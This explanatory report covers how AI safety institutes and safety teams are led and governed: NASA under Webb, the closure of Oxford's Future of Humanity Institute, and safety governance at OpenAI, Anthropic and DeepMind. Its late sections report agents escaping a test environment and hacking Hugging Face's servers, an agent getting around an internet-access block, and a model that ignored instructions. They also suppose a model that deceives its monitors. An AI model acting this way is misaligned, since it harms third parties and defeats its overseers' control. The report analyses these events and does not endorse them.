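Glenn (2026), in *Profit Pressures in Nonprofit Care*, comes closest to the subject of outside pressure. From 2012, American hospitals faced financial penalties if too many patients had to return soon after treatment. Glenn compared two groups of non-profit hospitals. Both reduced these returns, but those with no clinically trained executives did so faster than those that always had at least one. Responding to the penalties was mostly good because it meant improving care. A safety institute whose executives responded as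 readily to money would be in trouble if a funder rewarded reassuring reports. The difference between the groups disappeared when Glenn looked only at the chief executive instead of the whole senior team, which suggests that a non-specialist head can rely on the expertise of colleagues who have real authority.

### James Webb at NASA

James Webb, a lawyer, led NASA from February 1961 to October 1968, when it did most of the work needed to reach the Moon. He had been Truman's budget director in 1947, when Truman refused to sign the National Science Foundation bill, and then the second-ranking official at the State Department. Webb recalled telling President Kennedy that NASA needed a scientist or an engineer, and Kennedy replying that it needed somebody who understood policy.

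Webb kept the physicist Hugh Dryden as his deputy, and the engineer Robert Seamans ran daily operations. W. Henry Lambright's biography, *Powering Apollo* (1995), describes how the three men made major decisions together while Webb handled Congress and the White House. NASA's annual budget rose from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in four years.

Kennedy's recording of a White House meeting in November 1962 shows what Webb could do for his technical staff. NASA's head of human spaceflight wanted another $400 million to speed up the Moon landing. Kennedy asked whether the landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said it was one of several. He argued that scientists still had to learn basic things about space, and that a landing programme that deprived their work of money might fail. Kennedy disagreed with him in front of his staff but did not ask Congress for the extra money. Dryden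 or Seamans could have made the scientific argument, but Webb also knew how presidents and budgets worked, which made him harder to dismiss.

On 27 January 1967, a fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts during a test on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. Webb persuaded President Johnson to let NASA run the investigation. Most members of the review board worked for NASA, which invited suspicion, but the board's report that April severely criticised both the agency and the company that built the capsule.

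Webb did worse in front of Congress. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, sent the builder a harsh review of its work. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it at a hearing a month after the fire, Webb said he did not know of such a report, and officials who knew about the review did not correct him. A Senate committee later criticised NASA for failing to tell Congress about the builder's problems.

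Webb protected the agency by taking much of the public blame, and he forced changes among the managers at NASA and at the builder. That is a form of accountability, but he could not answer for warnings that had never reached him. Dryden had died in December 1965, so Webb had also lost the scientist who might have asked harder questions on his behalf.

A specialist in his place might not have prevented the fire, since experienced engineers had accepted the use of pure oxygen. But a head who is not a specialist needs a rule that serious technical warnings reach them in writing, and should regularly talk to engineers without their managers present.

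### Wallsten's founding director

Wallsten would not hire someone like Webb to start a research institute. He writes that founding one is "not a job for a convener or a manager" and that the director must be able to judge for themselves whether the work is good enough. He wants someone with standing in at least one of the institute's disciplines and credibility with both AI researchers and policymakers, who can build something that outlasts their tenure. His example is RAND, whose best period he attributes to the people it attracted and the judgement of the leaders who recruited them. He doesn't compare RAND with institutes that managers founded, so his view is an informed opinion rather than a finding.

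Webb's success is only a partial counterexample, because he did not found NASA. T. Keith Glennan, an engineer, had led it since it opened in 1958, with Dryden as his deputy, so Webb inherited people who could judge the work. NASA's failures could also be easier to spot, since anyone can see a rocket explode. A safety institute that overlooks a dangerous capability may publish a reassuring report, and nobody may notice the mistake for a year. A non-specialist leading such an institute therefore depends on technical deputies even more than Webb did.

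Wallsten is therefore probably right about founders. He thinks an institute's first five researchers will define it for a decade or more, and wants the director to choose them for the quality of their current work, even if they are junior. A general manager would have to rely on their reputations. Once good researchers and clear standards are in place, somebody with power must still be able to judge the work, but that person does not have to be the chief executive.

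### Two leaders

Some organisations make this division formal. A theatre may have an artistic director and a managing director, and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, pairs its physician leaders with administrators. At a safety institute, a chief executive would hold administrative authority and deal with politicians, while a scientific director would hold scientific authority. Groves and Oppenheimer worked roughly this way, although Groves was clearly the senior partner.

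There is little research on dual leadership, and it mostly concerns other kinds of organisation. Feigen, Jenkins and Warendh (2022), in *Is It Time to Consider Co-CEOs?*, looked at 87 listed companies with two chief executives and found average shareholder returns of 9.5 per cent a year, against 6.9 per cent for the relevant index. Companies that choose this arrangement may be unusual in other ways, so the gap is weak evidence of what a second leader adds.

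Krause, Priem and Love (2015), in *Who's in Charge Here?*, found that companies with two chief executives tended to do better when one had somewhat more power than the other, though a very large gap was harmful. Reid and Karambayya (2009) studied pairs of leaders in Canadian performing arts organisations and found that the effects of a conflict depended partly on whether the pair kept it between themselves or drew other people in. Neither result applies directly to a safety institute, but both suggest deciding in advance which leader has the last word.

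The two leaders can settle most disputes by checking who owns the decision, if the institute has already assigned each decision to one person. A few decisions need both leaders to agree, such as whether to accept $3 million from an AI company for a particular kind of test. If they still disagree after, say, ten working days, each should send the chair of the board a one-page argument, and the chair should decide. The chair should stay out of disputes about a report's conclusions.

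The chief executive should answer to the board for the whole organisation, since otherwise each leader can blame the other. The scientific director should answer separately to the board for the quality of the research. The board should appoint and appraise both. Only the board should be able to dismiss the scientific director, because a chief executive who could do so alone could use that power to end a serious disagreement between them.

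Two senior salaries are a heavy cost for an institute with a staff of 15. An institute that small may do better with a specialist head and an experienced operations director who controls payments and has the right to speak to the board directly.

### Selection criteria for three situations

| Situation | Who should lead | What to require | How to check before the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new institute | A specialist, with an operations director from the start | Sound judgement of other people's research, and no financial tie to an AI company | Give each candidate three unpublished reports, one with a serious flaw, and ask which they would publish |
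| An institute under political attack | An executive with political standing, alongside a protected scientific director | Contacts in more than one party, and a record of telling superiors unwelcome things | Ask for an example, then telephone the superior |
| An institute with weak internal management | A trained manager as chief executive, while the scientific leader keeps control of the research | Experience of repairing a similar organisation without losing its best staff | Speak to people who worked under the candidate, including some who left |

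For a new institute, the board should ask researchers from a rival school of thought whether the candidate treats their work fairly. A specialist who has publicly admitted a mistake is a better choice than one with more citations who never has. The operations director should start before the first researchers arrive, because a founder who spends the first year arranging leases and contracts has little time to judge anyone's work.

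An institute under attack should not appoint somebody whose only influence comes from friendship with the attackers. It also needs a deputy who can take over at once, since the US institute's rapid turnover shows how quickly an institute can lose its leader. When the attacker controls the appointment, the board, if there is one, should concentrate on the scientific director's contract and the publication rules, which may remain in force under a hostile chief executive.

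Weak management is a real problem, but it is also a convenient excuse for removing a scientist who has published something unwelcome, so the board should check when the complaints began. If late accounts and unanswered grievances go back years, appointing a chief executive is a reasonable remedy. One such proposal would have placed a chief executive alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If the complaints began the week after the scientist published a damaging report, the board should first find out who made them.

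The new chief executive needs to be given control of the budget and staffing procedures, in writing, before accepting the job. Otherwise researchers will keep taking their requests to the old leader, who will keep granting them.

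## Keeping the support of a host university

The leaders of a university centre can rarely get that kind of control in writing, because the university employs their staff and holds their grants. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) worked under this arrangement from 2005 until the university closed it in April 2024. Its researchers had unusual freedom for much of that time, but they lost it through decisions about hiring, grants and contracts. There is no public evidence that anyone at Oxford tried to change a finding.

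Most of what the public knows comes from FHI's side. Sandberg, who joined as a researcher in January 2006, admits that his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* draws on interviews with former staff, including some who criticised how FHI was run. The magazine that published it receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor. Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement.

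### What Bostrom spared his researchers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to study the largest questions about humanity's future, including how new technologies might end it. Money from a gift to Oxford by the IT entrepreneur James Martin was enough to employ a few people for three years. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy housed the institute.

Researchers did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in conventional academic ways. Bostrom told Ough that he thought of them as jewels and wanted to build a setting around them with "the smallest possible number of distractions". FHI's own administrators made this possible by handling the university's paperwork. One of them, Tanya Singh, sometimes worked 22 hours a day.

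This freedom depended on money. In its early years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was the largest in the faculty's history at the time. Sandberg says that unrestricted funding let FHI expand in whatever direction it thought most useful.

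FHI produced a great deal. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) did the same for threats to human survival in general. Owain Evans and two junior colleagues helped create a test of AI systems' truthfulness that major developers still use. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the protection. *Superintelligence* appeared before the big grants, and in FHI's first two years, when its researchers were least sheltered, they produced 40 journal papers and five books, though they did some of that work mainly to satisfy funders.

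Researchers had more freedom than job security. Most had contracts of two or three years, and FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of the people it hired. Sandberg defends this as the only practical way to part with people who were a poor fit, since dismissing anyone at Oxford was "basically impossible". But it also meant that FHI repeatedly needed the university's permission to hire just to stay the same size.

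### How the relationship failed

Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. Ough writes that it had outgrown the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty had too few administrators to process so many appointments, which is one reason FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million.

FHI's hosts also gave it little credit for its successes. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. A philosophy faculty might hire somebody to teach Plato for forty years, whereas Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, change topics when a better one came along, and work with companies and charities. This created a lot of extra administration for the faculty, in return for work that its discipline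 did not especially reward.

FHI's administrators measured the burden in a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, it took that many emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

The faculty had complaints too. FHI staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without completing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Each lapse was trivial, but a faculty officer who keeps chasing a group about such things will probably not hurry to help when it needs something important.

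In 2020 FHI lost permission to hire or raise funds. Sandberg says the faculty imposed the freeze, while Ough says the university did. This matters because an appeal to the university could work only if the faculty had acted alone. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed the measures were meant to throttle FHI.

A hiring freeze is especially damaging to an institute that relies on short contracts. Suppose 40 people have two-year contracts with evenly spread end dates. If the institute can neither renew nor replace them, it will have 20 people after a year and nobody after two. Oxford allowed FHI some exceptions, so it shrank more slowly, but by June 2022 it was back to its 2017 size.

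The restrictions also stopped particular research projects. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit led a project to forecast the spread of the disease. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Nobody has suggested that Oxford disliked what the forecasts might show, but the public lost them just as it would have if someone had suppressed them.

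FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to raise its case for more autonomy with the vice-chancellor, who runs the university. Staff told Ough that this "did not go down well". This is unsurprising, because FHI was asking a rich donor to pressure the university over how it governed one of its departments. Universities should be wary of such requests, even when the donor is right.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who had built FHI's training programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. He sent the letter to Bostrom, FHI staff and some allies, but somebody else passed it on and it reached the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "set us back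 administratively by about a year".

Singh left in June 2022, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its own website.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence and used a racial slur. He published the email himself, repudiating it and apologizing. The university suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing FHI work. His staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, but Ough was told that officials refused to discuss it with them, saying it was a matter for the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to work.

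Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned in March 2024 that FHI was closing when a university IT worker came to ask for his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

### The competing explanations

Most former staff blame bureaucracy. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. Bostrom says new rules and procedures were introduced around 2019 and 2020 "to throw sand into the gears".

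Other former members think FHI brought much of this on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run it in the early 2010s, wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt's letter made a similar point about the director's priorities. Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how the rest of the university would take its messages. His admission deserves extra weight because he otherwise defends the institute.

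Oxford has explained very little. It thanked the researchers and told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

That last explanation is probably the best supported, since it fits both sides' accounts. Sandberg, too, says the faculty could not handle the hiring. An insider's account quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had grown too big for its hole. A commenter in the same discussion had heard that the university particularly disliked FHI's hiring of many junior people, but another replied that this was at most a minor factor.

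Lack of capacity doesn't entirely excuse the faculty, because money can pay for administrators. Three per cent of the £13.3 million grant, about £400,000, would have paid for two administrators for four years if each cost £50,000 a year. The public accounts don't show whether either side proposed this or whether university rules would have allowed it.

The subject of the research seems a less likely cause. The same faculty contains the Institute for Ethics in AI, whose *About the Institute* page lists safety and governance among its topics. The philosophers may still have disliked FHI's version of the subject, since an academic from another department told Ough that they "didn't have much regard for it".

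The 1996 email may have contributed to FHI's closure, but it did not cause the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. In the forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone who took part in an earlier review of FHI's place at Oxford says that relations were "highly dysfunctional" before the controversy. The university also told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure. But the faculty decided not to renew the contracts only months after his suspension ended, when FHI had few supporters and the email had made it more embarrassing to defend. FHI's reputation had also suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and donor to related causes whose business collapsed in late 2022. Without Oxford's internal papers, outsiders can't tell whether a quieter 2023 would have saved the institute or only delayed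 its closure.

### Three ways to save it

FHI's senior staff discussed several rescue plans, according to Ough. Under one, Bostrom would have remained in charge of research while a chief executive took over management. This would have addressed Cotton-Barratt's main complaints and given the faculty a contact with time to deal with it. It would have been most useful around 2017, when the large grants began. After 2020 a new chief executive would have inherited the freeze, and FHI might have needed the faculty's permission even to create the post.

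Another plan was to move to the Faculty of Physics or to one of Oxford's colleges. A larger department with more experience of big grants might have had the administrators that philosophy lacked. But FHI would still have had to follow the university's pay scales and many of its other rules, and it would have kept its reputation for being difficult. The talks with physics failed. FHI staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotage, but Ough reports no evidence of this.

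FHI could also have left Oxford altogether. Staff were reluctant to give up the university's name, which was reasonable because it had helped a small group with strange interests get a hearing from governments and other academics. But the name became less useful each year as the freeze left FHI with fewer people who could make use of it. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

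### One institute that stayed and one that left

The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. It worked under the same philosophy faculty as FHI and studied some of the same subjects, including risks from AI and the ethics of the distant future. But it looked much more like an ordinary academic department. Its researchers organised their work by discipline, published widely in peer-reviewed journals, and ran a programme that sent young economists on to universities such as Stanford and MIT.

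Ough cites the Global Priorities Institute as a comparable body that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. It has since closed too, at the end of July 2025, 15 months after the Future of Humanity Institute. Its farewell page gives no reason, so we shouldn't assume that Oxford forced it to close. Conventional academic work may well make a host university more supportive, but this case doesn't prove that such work keeps an institute open.

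The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. It had grown out of a programme that the political scientist Allan Dafoe started at FHI in 2017, and had become FHI's largest team. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Its founders also expected much lower administrative costs, and most of the researchers in their network already worked elsewhere.

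GovAI was the most successful of the three at staying open, and was still operating in 2026. It left the university within about a year of the freeze, while it still had a full team and a willing funder. But outsiders still had power over it. According to the forum page *Centre for the Governance of AI*, it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, roughly four-fifths of the funding listed there. A team that leaves a university may depend on a donor instead, and then it faces the same risks as any freestanding institute with one main funder.

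### Managing the host

An institute has the most bargaining power just before a donor transfers a large gift to the university, because the university wants the money and has not yet received it. FHI was in this position just before its 2018 grant. A director in this position should settle four things with the university in writing.

One senior administrator should be responsible for the relationship with the faculty, which means knowing what the faculty needs and making sure it gets it. When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived at FHI in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. By his own account, he began meeting the man once a month to go through FHI's plans. Nearly everything FHI wanted turned out to be possible, though sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been skipping. The official later gave up part of a public holiday to help a researcher's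 wife with a visa problem.

The administrator also needs authority over the institute's own researchers. If a famous professor refuses to fill in a travel form, the director should back the administrator. Arguing about such rules uses up goodwill that the institute will need when a rule does obstruct research. An ally among the faculty's academics can also help by explaining each side to the other.

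**A service agreement.** This is a written list of what the host will do, how quickly, and what the institute will do in return. Someone senior in the central university should sign it as well as the faculty, so that neither can blame the other for a delay. The periods below are suggestions:

| Subject | What the host agrees to | What the institute agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Decide on each post within 30 working days | Submit a staffing plan every year |
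| Grants | Release money within 20 working days of final approval | Consult the faculty before applying |
| Outside specialists | Provide a standard contract for people such as software engineers | Give an early estimate of how many it will need |
| Growth | Add administrators when the institute passes agreed staff numbers | Pay for them out of its grants |
| University rules | Explain which rules apply and give notice of new ones | Follow them, and pay its own bills |
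| Freezes | Give written reasons and an end date, and exempt contract renewals | Fix the stated problem by an agreed date |
| Disputes | Name a senior official outside the faculty to decide them | Use that official before asking a donor to intervene |

The university and the institute should review the agreement every year, and whenever the institute's staff has grown by half, because an arrangement that suits four researchers will not suit 40. A university that has run out of capacity may still need to pause hiring, and the agreement should allow this. The clause on freezes would require the university to state what has to change before hiring can resume.

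When the university suspended Bostrom, FHI's staff had nobody to speak for them. The university was entitled to investigate him and to keep him away from colleagues while it did so, but it should not have left the rest of the staff without a representative. An institute should name a deputy in advance and have the host confirm in writing that this person may sign contracts, manage staff and negotiate if the director is ill, suspended or dismissed. The deputy should already attend the regular meetings with the faculty, so that they know each other before a crisis.

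The agreement with the university should let either side end the arrangement with, say, 12 months' notice. It should also specify who keeps the institute's name, website and data, and how doctoral students would finish their degrees. The donor's contract matters just as much, because unless it allows unspent money to follow the researchers to a new host, the university may be able to keep the money or return it, and the team will leave without funding.

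Some hosts will not agree to all of these terms. A university may reasonably object to a clause that lets a centre take its grants when it leaves, and a small institute may have to accept less. It can still set a private deadline. For example, if a freeze has lasted six months without written reasons, its leaders could start talking to other hosts and registering a charity. GovAI's move suggests that they should do this while most of their researchers are still under contract, because each departure leaves fewer researchers for a new host to take in.

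## Protecting safety staff inside an AI company

GovAI could leave Oxford because its researchers needed little besides salaries and somewhere to work. Safety researchers at an AI company usually need its unreleased models and thousands of its computer chips, and their managers know they cannot take those with them if they leave. The company also pays them, checks what they publish and sells the product they are testing.

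### How commercial pressure reaches researchers

Large experiments on AI models need expensive chips that the company could use to train its next product or serve paying customers. Executives decide which teams get the chips, and a safety team with too few has to run smaller experiments or wait, even if nobody has told it to stop.

Release deadlines can lead companies to cut safety tests short. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests other companies' models. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, he says that without hard constraints, a company can persuade itself that it must cut testing "a little bit short" to keep up with competitors.

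Companies also review papers and talks before staff present them. This is reasonable because a paper on how a model fails may reveal how it works. But a reviewer who dislikes a finding can delay it by requesting small changes until months after the model goes on sale. Some critics prefer to leave. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. She wanted a neutral body to do this work, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside.

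Many researchers receive part of their pay in shares. OpenAI recently bought back shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, and a stock market listing could value it at up to $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Shares worth $2 million at the first valuation would be worth about $2.35 million at the second. A researcher whose finding delays the listing would delay that gain for themselves and their colleagues. Until 2024, OpenAI could also threaten to cancel shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised after journalists reported the terms, and the company dropped them.

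Executives can also break up a team. Its members may keep their jobs, but they lose their shared budget, their plans and a manager who could argue for them.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years.

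The promise was smaller than it sounded because the amount promised did not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips when it made the promise and a million three years later. The team's 20,000 chips would then be 2 per cent of the total. The company also set no yearly minimum, so it could postpone most of the allocation and still claim to be keeping the promise.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about six unnamed people, that the team had never come close to receiving 20 per cent and that executives had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI published no figures to settle the matter. Leike resigned that month and said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. He also said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", a complaint repeated in Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Leike had an interest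 in the dispute, but he spoke on the record and had led the team.

Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Commercial pressure may not have been the only reason. Sutskever had reportedly played a key part in the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and an executive who has just survived such an attempt may be reluctant to support a team led by someone behind it. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which reports Sutskever's role, covers the dismissal in April 2024 of two researchers who had both worked on Superalignment.

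To make a more reliable promise, a company should give its safety team a share of the computing power available each quarter and count what the team received, not what it could have requested. Someone outside the executives' control should report that figure to the board.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI later dissolved two more groups, AGI Readiness in 2024 and Mission Alignment in early 2026. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily, and the company placed the safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers an earlier say in how the company designs and launches models, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*.

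Chen has a point, because a safety team that first sees a model a week before launch can change very little. But Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and safety, a conflict similar to the one that investigators of the space shuttle Columbia accident criticised at NASA.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two accounts largely agree about the new arrangement, with separate leaders handling cyberattacks and biological threats from within existing teams. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Jain. The accounts differ mostly on whether this still counts as a team.

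The more important question is whether anyone still looks at all the risks together. Suppose a model is fairly good at both breaking into computers and deceiving the people who monitor it. Each specialist might pass it, even though the combination is dangerous. Jain would have to notice that danger on top of her other duties.

A safety team that expects to exist for only a year or two will struggle to finish long research, whatever the reason for breaking it up. OpenAI's changes don't prove that it was trying to weaken its critics. The upheaval went well beyond safety, since its chief revenue officer and chief operating officer also left in 2026.

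### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, into its offices for six days to investigate, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and two of them had helped to investigate the attack. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired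 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied sharing company secrets and called the reasons for the dismissals a pretext.

OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that it never fires people for raising concerns. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI did not say what information they mishandled.

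Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that three weeks earlier Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had apparently tolerated that, which counts in its favour. It would help to know whether OpenAI also dismisses engineers who share equally sensitive material with a supplier.

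Even if the dismissals were justified, they can frighten colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong and so can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. A company can reduce this fear by giving each employee who works with an outside evaluator a written list of what they may share. It can also require the board's safety committee to approve any dismissal of safety staff over contact with evaluators. OpenAI's statement mentions an internal investigation but no such approval.

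### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as cyberattacks. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can approve or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

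In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified each clause of the April 2025 version by how strongly it pushed people to act, from allowing an action to demanding it. They found that the chief executive appoints the advisory group's members and chair, decides its resources, and can act without it. The framework explicitly states that the group cannot "filibuster". It also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more careful than the rival.

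Their conclusion that the framework requires nothing is less convincing. They base it partly on the framework being only a PDF file, but by that standard hardly any company policy would require anything. They also write that Altman helps lead the board committee. He did when it began in May 2024, but that September the company made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). These errors do not affect the finding about the chief executive's power over the advisory group, which comes from the framework's own text.

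The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose the change. Although the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept a 26 per cent stake and Microsoft held 27 per cent, according to Fortune (2026), only the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to Mondaq. The safety committee is part of the foundation's board and can stop a product's release, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports. In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI also accepted that the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety.

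Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by opponents of the reorganisation, calls the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. The main weakness is that the foundation oversees the company with nearly the same directors. When the deal closed, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Delaware required at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), but this still allows a large overlap.

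The foundation's directors also choose their own successors. In November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. A director who expects the same outcome may hesitate to stop a release, even if the law supports doing so.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

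METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The companies differ more in who decides what happens when a model crosses one.

The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's scaling policy had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to go ahead. They had to tell the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before doing so. The company designated a member of staff as the officer, and the policy gave that person no special protection from removal. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. His seniority made him hard to ignore, but he also shared responsibility for building the models and owned part of the company.

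Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose members have no financial stake in the company. It can elect a majority of the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust cannot stop a release itself, and replacing directors would take far longer than the few days there might be before a disputed launch.

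When Anthropic dropped its categorical promise in February 2026, it also weakened the position of anyone inside the company who wanted a delay. An officer could previously point to a threshold and a missing safeguard, but would now also have to persuade colleagues that Anthropic led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, both of which executives can argue about for weeks.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework assigned internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, to review and approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Google's executives control who sits on these councils. The executives answer to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the shareholders' votes. Alphabet has no equivalent of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's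 trust.

| Decision-maker | Power over a release | Who appoints and removes them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | Approves or rejects safety advice | The company's board |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | The chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can stop a release | The foundation's board, which chooses its own members |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decided together under the 2025 policy | The board appoints the chief executive; the company designates the officer |
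| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only indirect, by electing most of the board | The trustees choose their successors |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Approve the response to a dangerous capability under the February 2025 framework | Google's executives |

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times after the attack on Hugging Face. In early August it paused part of the work on Astra, an unreleased model that might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August it said it had imposed a two-week halt on the training that prepares models for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September it paused more training after an agent got around a block on internet access. It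 also cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which often ignored instructions.

OpenAI's new monitoring alone increased its use of computing power by about 20 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This extra computing power is used to watch current models, whereas the 20 per cent that OpenAI promised in 2023 was for long-term research.

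Press accounts attribute the August pause to the company, not to a particular person or committee. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his delegate. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese, who explained that teams had to bring their training runs up to the new requirements, and "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". So executives' backing made the safety rules binding on the researchers who wanted to train models. If Altman had refused to pause, the advisory group could not have forced him. The board committee could have stopped a release, though the public accounts don't show whether it threatened to.

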